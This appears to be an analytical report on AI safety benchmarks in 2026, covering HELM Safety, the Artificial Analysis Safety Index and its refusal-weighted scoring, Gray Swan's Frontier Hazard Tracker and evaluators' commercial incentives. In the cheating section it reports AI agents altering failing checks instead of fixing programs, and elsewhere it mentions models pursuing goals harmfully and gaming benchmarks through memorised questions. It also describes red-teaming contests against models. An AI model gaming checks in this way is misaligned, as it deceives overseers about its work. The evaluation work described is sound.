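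Kaiyom and colleagues first looked for results that model developers or the tests' creators had already reported for 24 models on the five tests. They found 17 of a possible 120, plus nine for earlier versions of the models. Thirteen models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and all three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1, had no results at all. The team then ran all five tests on all 24 models.

By 2026 HELM Safety covered 81 models but had become less useful for telling them apart. Stanford AIMS Lab's pages on *XSTest*, *SimpleSafetyTests* and *HarmBench* mark these three of HELM Safety's five tests as saturated. HELM gives models HarmBench's requests directly, whereas the original benchmark also tested models under attack, so a high HarmBench score on HELM shows only that a model refuses plain requests.

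Stanford ran the tests itself, so the growth from 24 models to 81 doesn't show that labs adopted them. Baack and colleagues found no safety benchmarks in the launch announcements of 2025. Labs usually put safety results in system cards, and those results are hard to compare. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, notes that labs have described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing them with those of their own previous model. In its July 2026 ranking of four models, FAR.AI estimated that defeating the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol would cost an attacker over 100 times as much as defeating those of xAI's Grok 4.5.

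### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index

Artificial Analysis, a company best known for ranking models by ability, speed and price, added a safety ranking, the Safety Index, on 1 December 2026. In *Toward a safer future* (2026), the company says the index is meant to help "users and decision-makers" choose models. The index combines the company's versions of four public tests (FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench) with its own test, AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether a model keeps refusing when a user tries to get around its safeguards.

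The company developed a catalogue of risks for businesses with NVIDIA and Microsoft and launched it alongside the index. Another 24 organisations supported the work, including the security company CrowdStrike, Hugging Face and Gray Swan, which publishes its own safety rankings. The catalogue has five areas, and the index so far tests parts of two.

| Area | In the index now | Examples left for later |
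|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Help with attacks | Harmful use of software tools |
| Content | Self-harm, child safety, weapons of mass harm | Sexual images of people who haven't consented |
| Data protection | Nothing | Disclosure of personal information |
| Human-AI interaction | Nothing | Deception, flattery, manipulative design |
| Bias | Nothing | Profiling, marginalisation |

Artificial Analysis left out bias, manipulation and ideological preference because the right answer is a matter of judgement, and it left out privacy because it depends heavily on context. It began with harms that nearly everyone condemns and that its partners considered most pressing, and it plans to cover more. The dispute over "ideological neutrality" in US government purchasing suggests this caution is sensible. If models lost points for a contested kind of bias, some readers would stop trusting the index's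 other scores too.

But the omissions make the index less useful to many of the buyers it is meant to help. It mainly measures how a model responds to users who want to do harm or who are in danger. A company that runs a public chatbot needs this information, but a bank that wants a model to summarise loan applications for its staff has more reason to worry about leaked customer data or biased summaries. Two models with the same safety score could differ greatly on both.

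Artificial Analysis begins its launch article for the index with recent incidents in which models did harm while persistently pursuing a goal. The index doesn't test for this problem either. The original request in such cases may be acceptable, so a test of refusals wouldn't reveal the fault.

### Scoring a model that refuses everything

A model that refuses every request never helps an attacker, but it never helps anyone else either. Artificial Analysis therefore measures two rates, the share of harmful requests that a model refuses (R) and the share of harmless requests that it answers (C). It combines them in a "refusal-weighted mean", which gives refusals more weight because the harms are so serious. In the simplest version of such a mean, with a weight w above one half,

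Score = wR + (1 − w)C

Suppose a hypothetical safety ranking bases two-thirds of a model's score on the percentage of harmful requests it refuses and one-third on the percentage of harmless requests it answers. A model that refuses every request would score 67. A model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 75% of harmless ones would score lower, at 65.

The harmonic mean avoids this result because a very low value of either R or C pulls the whole score down. HiveTrace, which publishes another safety leaderboard, uses this average. With the same weights as before, it is 1 / (w/R + (1 − w)/C), which falls to zero as C does.

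| Hypothetical model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests answered | Ordinary weighted mean | Harmonic mean, same weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 0% | 67 | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 100% | 33 | 0 |
| Mediocre on both | 60% | 75% | 65 | 64 |
| Good on both | 95% | 80% | 90 | 89 |

The two averages are nearly the same for ordinary models but completely different for extreme ones. Either could be called a "refusal-weighted mean", so a buyer would need to know which one produced a score.

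Even then, a single score can hide important differences between models. On the ordinary mean above, a model that refuses 98% of harmful requests and answers 60% of harmless ones scores 85, and so does one that refuses 80% and answers 96%. The first might suit a homework helper for children, but it would frustrate a security company whose staff regularly ask legitimate questions about malware. Artificial Analysis also charts refusal rates separately, which is more useful to either customer than the combined score.

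### Safety beside capability

People already visit Artificial Analysis to choose models. In September 2026 the company's home page, *AI Model & API Providers Analysis*, offered recommendations based on a visitor's priorities for intelligence, speed and cost, but not safety. The December launch article plots models' safety scores against their scores on the Intelligence Index, the company's measure of ability. Someone who would never look up a safety benchmark may now come across one while comparing products, and a lab that watches the capability ranking will find a poor safety score harder to ignore.

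The safety index is less protected against contamination than the Intelligence Index. In October Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the Intelligence Index so that 60% of it comes from tests with private questions or withheld answers, whereas four of the five safety tests are public. Memorising test questions may help even more with refusals than with programming, because a model only has to recognise a harmful request to turn it down. Suppose 80% of the harmful requests in an index are public. A model that has learned to refuse all of those, but refuses only 80% of requests it hasn't seen, would have a measured refusal rate of 96%.

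The index also treats open-weight models more strictly. Artificial Analysis runs them on its own computers without separate safety filters, but it tests closed models through their developers' services, with any filters those include. This makes sense for judging the danger to the public, since a person planning misuse could download an open model and leave the filters off. It is too harsh a test for a company that would run the model behind a good filter. (CAISI acknowledged a similar problem in its comparison of GLM-5.2 with American models.)

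### The Frontier Hazard Tracker

Gray Swan writes its own safety tests and keeps the questions private. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* contains 17 benchmarks and 78 reports on individual models. It covers some subjects that Artificial Analysis postponed, such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them too readily).

Three of the reports from November 2026 show what a buyer can learn. Lower figures are better in the first three columns.

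| Model | Attempts that got help with chemical weapons | Attempts that got help with biological weapons | Runs in which the model cheated | Results in the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% | 0.8% | 16 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% | 1.1% | 9 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% | 8.0% | 8 |

The cheating test is probably the most relevant to businesses that use AI agents. A programming agent cheats if, for example, it alters a failing check instead of fixing the program. Gray Swan averages the results of 25 scenarios based on ordinary tasks. If models cheated as often in a company's own work as in those scenarios, then in 1,000 runs each, Astra would cheat about eight times and Neon about 80. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated in 18.6% of test runs, equivalent to 186 in 1,000.

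Many models have scores for only some of the tests. The chemical weapons benchmark covers 54 models and the cheating benchmark 20, so a buyer comparing two models may find that one has no score on the relevant test. Gray Swan runs the tests and says it publishes every result, so the gaps don't come from labs hiding bad results, as they can in a launch table.

Outsiders can't check Gray Swan's private questions for faults, whereas anyone can examine individual models' answers to HELM Safety's tests.

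Gray Swan gets new material for its tests from public contests in which people try to make unnamed models misbehave. In its November contest, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts and succeeded in 2.8% of them. The success rate was lowest against OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, at 0.3%, and highest against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, at 11.4%.

The tracker has begun to attract press coverage. Whitehead (2026) used the tracker's results to compare models in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, an article on the news site iAfrica, and the headline also included the finding that open models fared worst. Whitehead treated a safety score as a measure of quality, but one article is weak evidence of wider recognition. Gray Swan also offers journalists summaries, charts and a citation line, so coverage of the tracker could come to depend on Gray Swan's account as much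 as launch stories depend on the labs' accounts.

### What businesses do with safety scores

Most evidence that businesses want safety scores comes from companies that sell them. Credo AI's *Model Trust Scores* reports that businesses repeatedly asked whether they could use DeepSeek's R1 model. Credo AI proposes that businesses first exclude models that fail fixed requirements, such as security, and then judge the rest for a particular use. F5's *CASI and ARS Leaderboards* uses F5's own testing product to rate how well models resist manipulation, including when they work as agents.

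These companies would benefit from the impression that demand is strong. But Credo AI's procedure fits Hardy and colleagues' interviews, in which benchmark scores were more useful for ruling models out than for choosing them. If buyers use safety scores the same way, the scores will matter most as a minimum requirement. FAR.AI suggests that governments could set such a requirement when they buy AI. Company report cards would help at another stage, when a buyer examines the supplier. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* describes the Future of Life Institute's grades as more useful for examining suppliers than for ranking products.

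A minimum safety grade is hard to write into a contract because the standard behind the grade can change. The industry group MLCommons explains in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that a good grade means a system appears at least as safe as a set of currently available models, "not that it is risk free". If the models in that set become safer, a system will have to be safer to earn the same grade, and a contract that names only the grade will then set a different minimum. MLCommons also warns of substantial uncertainty in the results and notes that its test uses single artificial prompts instead of long conversations.

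It is too early to judge how labs and buyers will respond to the Artificial Analysis index, which appeared in early December 2026. A lab needs time to retrain and retest a model, and a large organisation may take months to change its purchasing rules.

### Evaluators with something to sell

NVIDIA develops AI models and also supplies tools for testing them. On the day Artificial Analysis launched its index, NVIDIA announced Model Risk Bench, a set of tools for businesses to which Microsoft and others contributed. According to *助力AI管控* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, a business can use the tools to choose a model, look for weaknesses, retrain the model to correct them and test it again. The business can then run the retrained model using NVIDIA's NIM software.

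NVIDIA had also been a partner in a cybersecurity index that Artificial Analysis (2026) launched in September. A company that sells models helped write the catalogue of risks behind the Safety Index, and industry partners helped decide which harms it would cover first. None of this shows that NVIDIA influenced a score.

Retesting a model after a repair can also give false reassurance. A business that retrains a model until it passes a particular set of questions may have fixed little else, as happened with face analysis software after Gender Shades. The business would need new questions for the second test.

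Commercial interests can push evaluators in opposite directions. An evaluator that sells analyses to labs, as Arena does, has a reason not to offend them, while one that sells protection has a reason to make models look unsafe. Gray Swan may have this second incentive. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to defeat in its November contest, and on 2 December Gray Swan added a result for the same model labelled "Gray Swan Cygnet", after one of its own products. If that version does better, the tracker will also serve as advertising for the product. The same update added a credit to Meta on the cheating benchmark, which suggests that Meta, itself an AI lab, had some part in a test that ranks labs.

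Gray Swan publishes an independence policy and a log of changes, invites readers to report errors, and lets anyone reuse its charts and data. Artificial Analysis describes its work as independent and publishes its methods. These steps make changes to scores or rules easier to notice, but outsiders can't use them to judge whether the private questions are fair.

Comparing the two rankings would partly show whether a lab had trained for the test. Both test whether models refuse to help with weapons, but Artificial Analysis uses mostly public questions and Gray Swan uses private ones. If a lab's results improved sharply on the public questions and not at all on the private ones, the lab probably trained for the test. Gray Swan is one of the organisations that supported Artificial Analysis' catalogue of risks, so the two evaluators are not entirely separate, which weakens the comparison.
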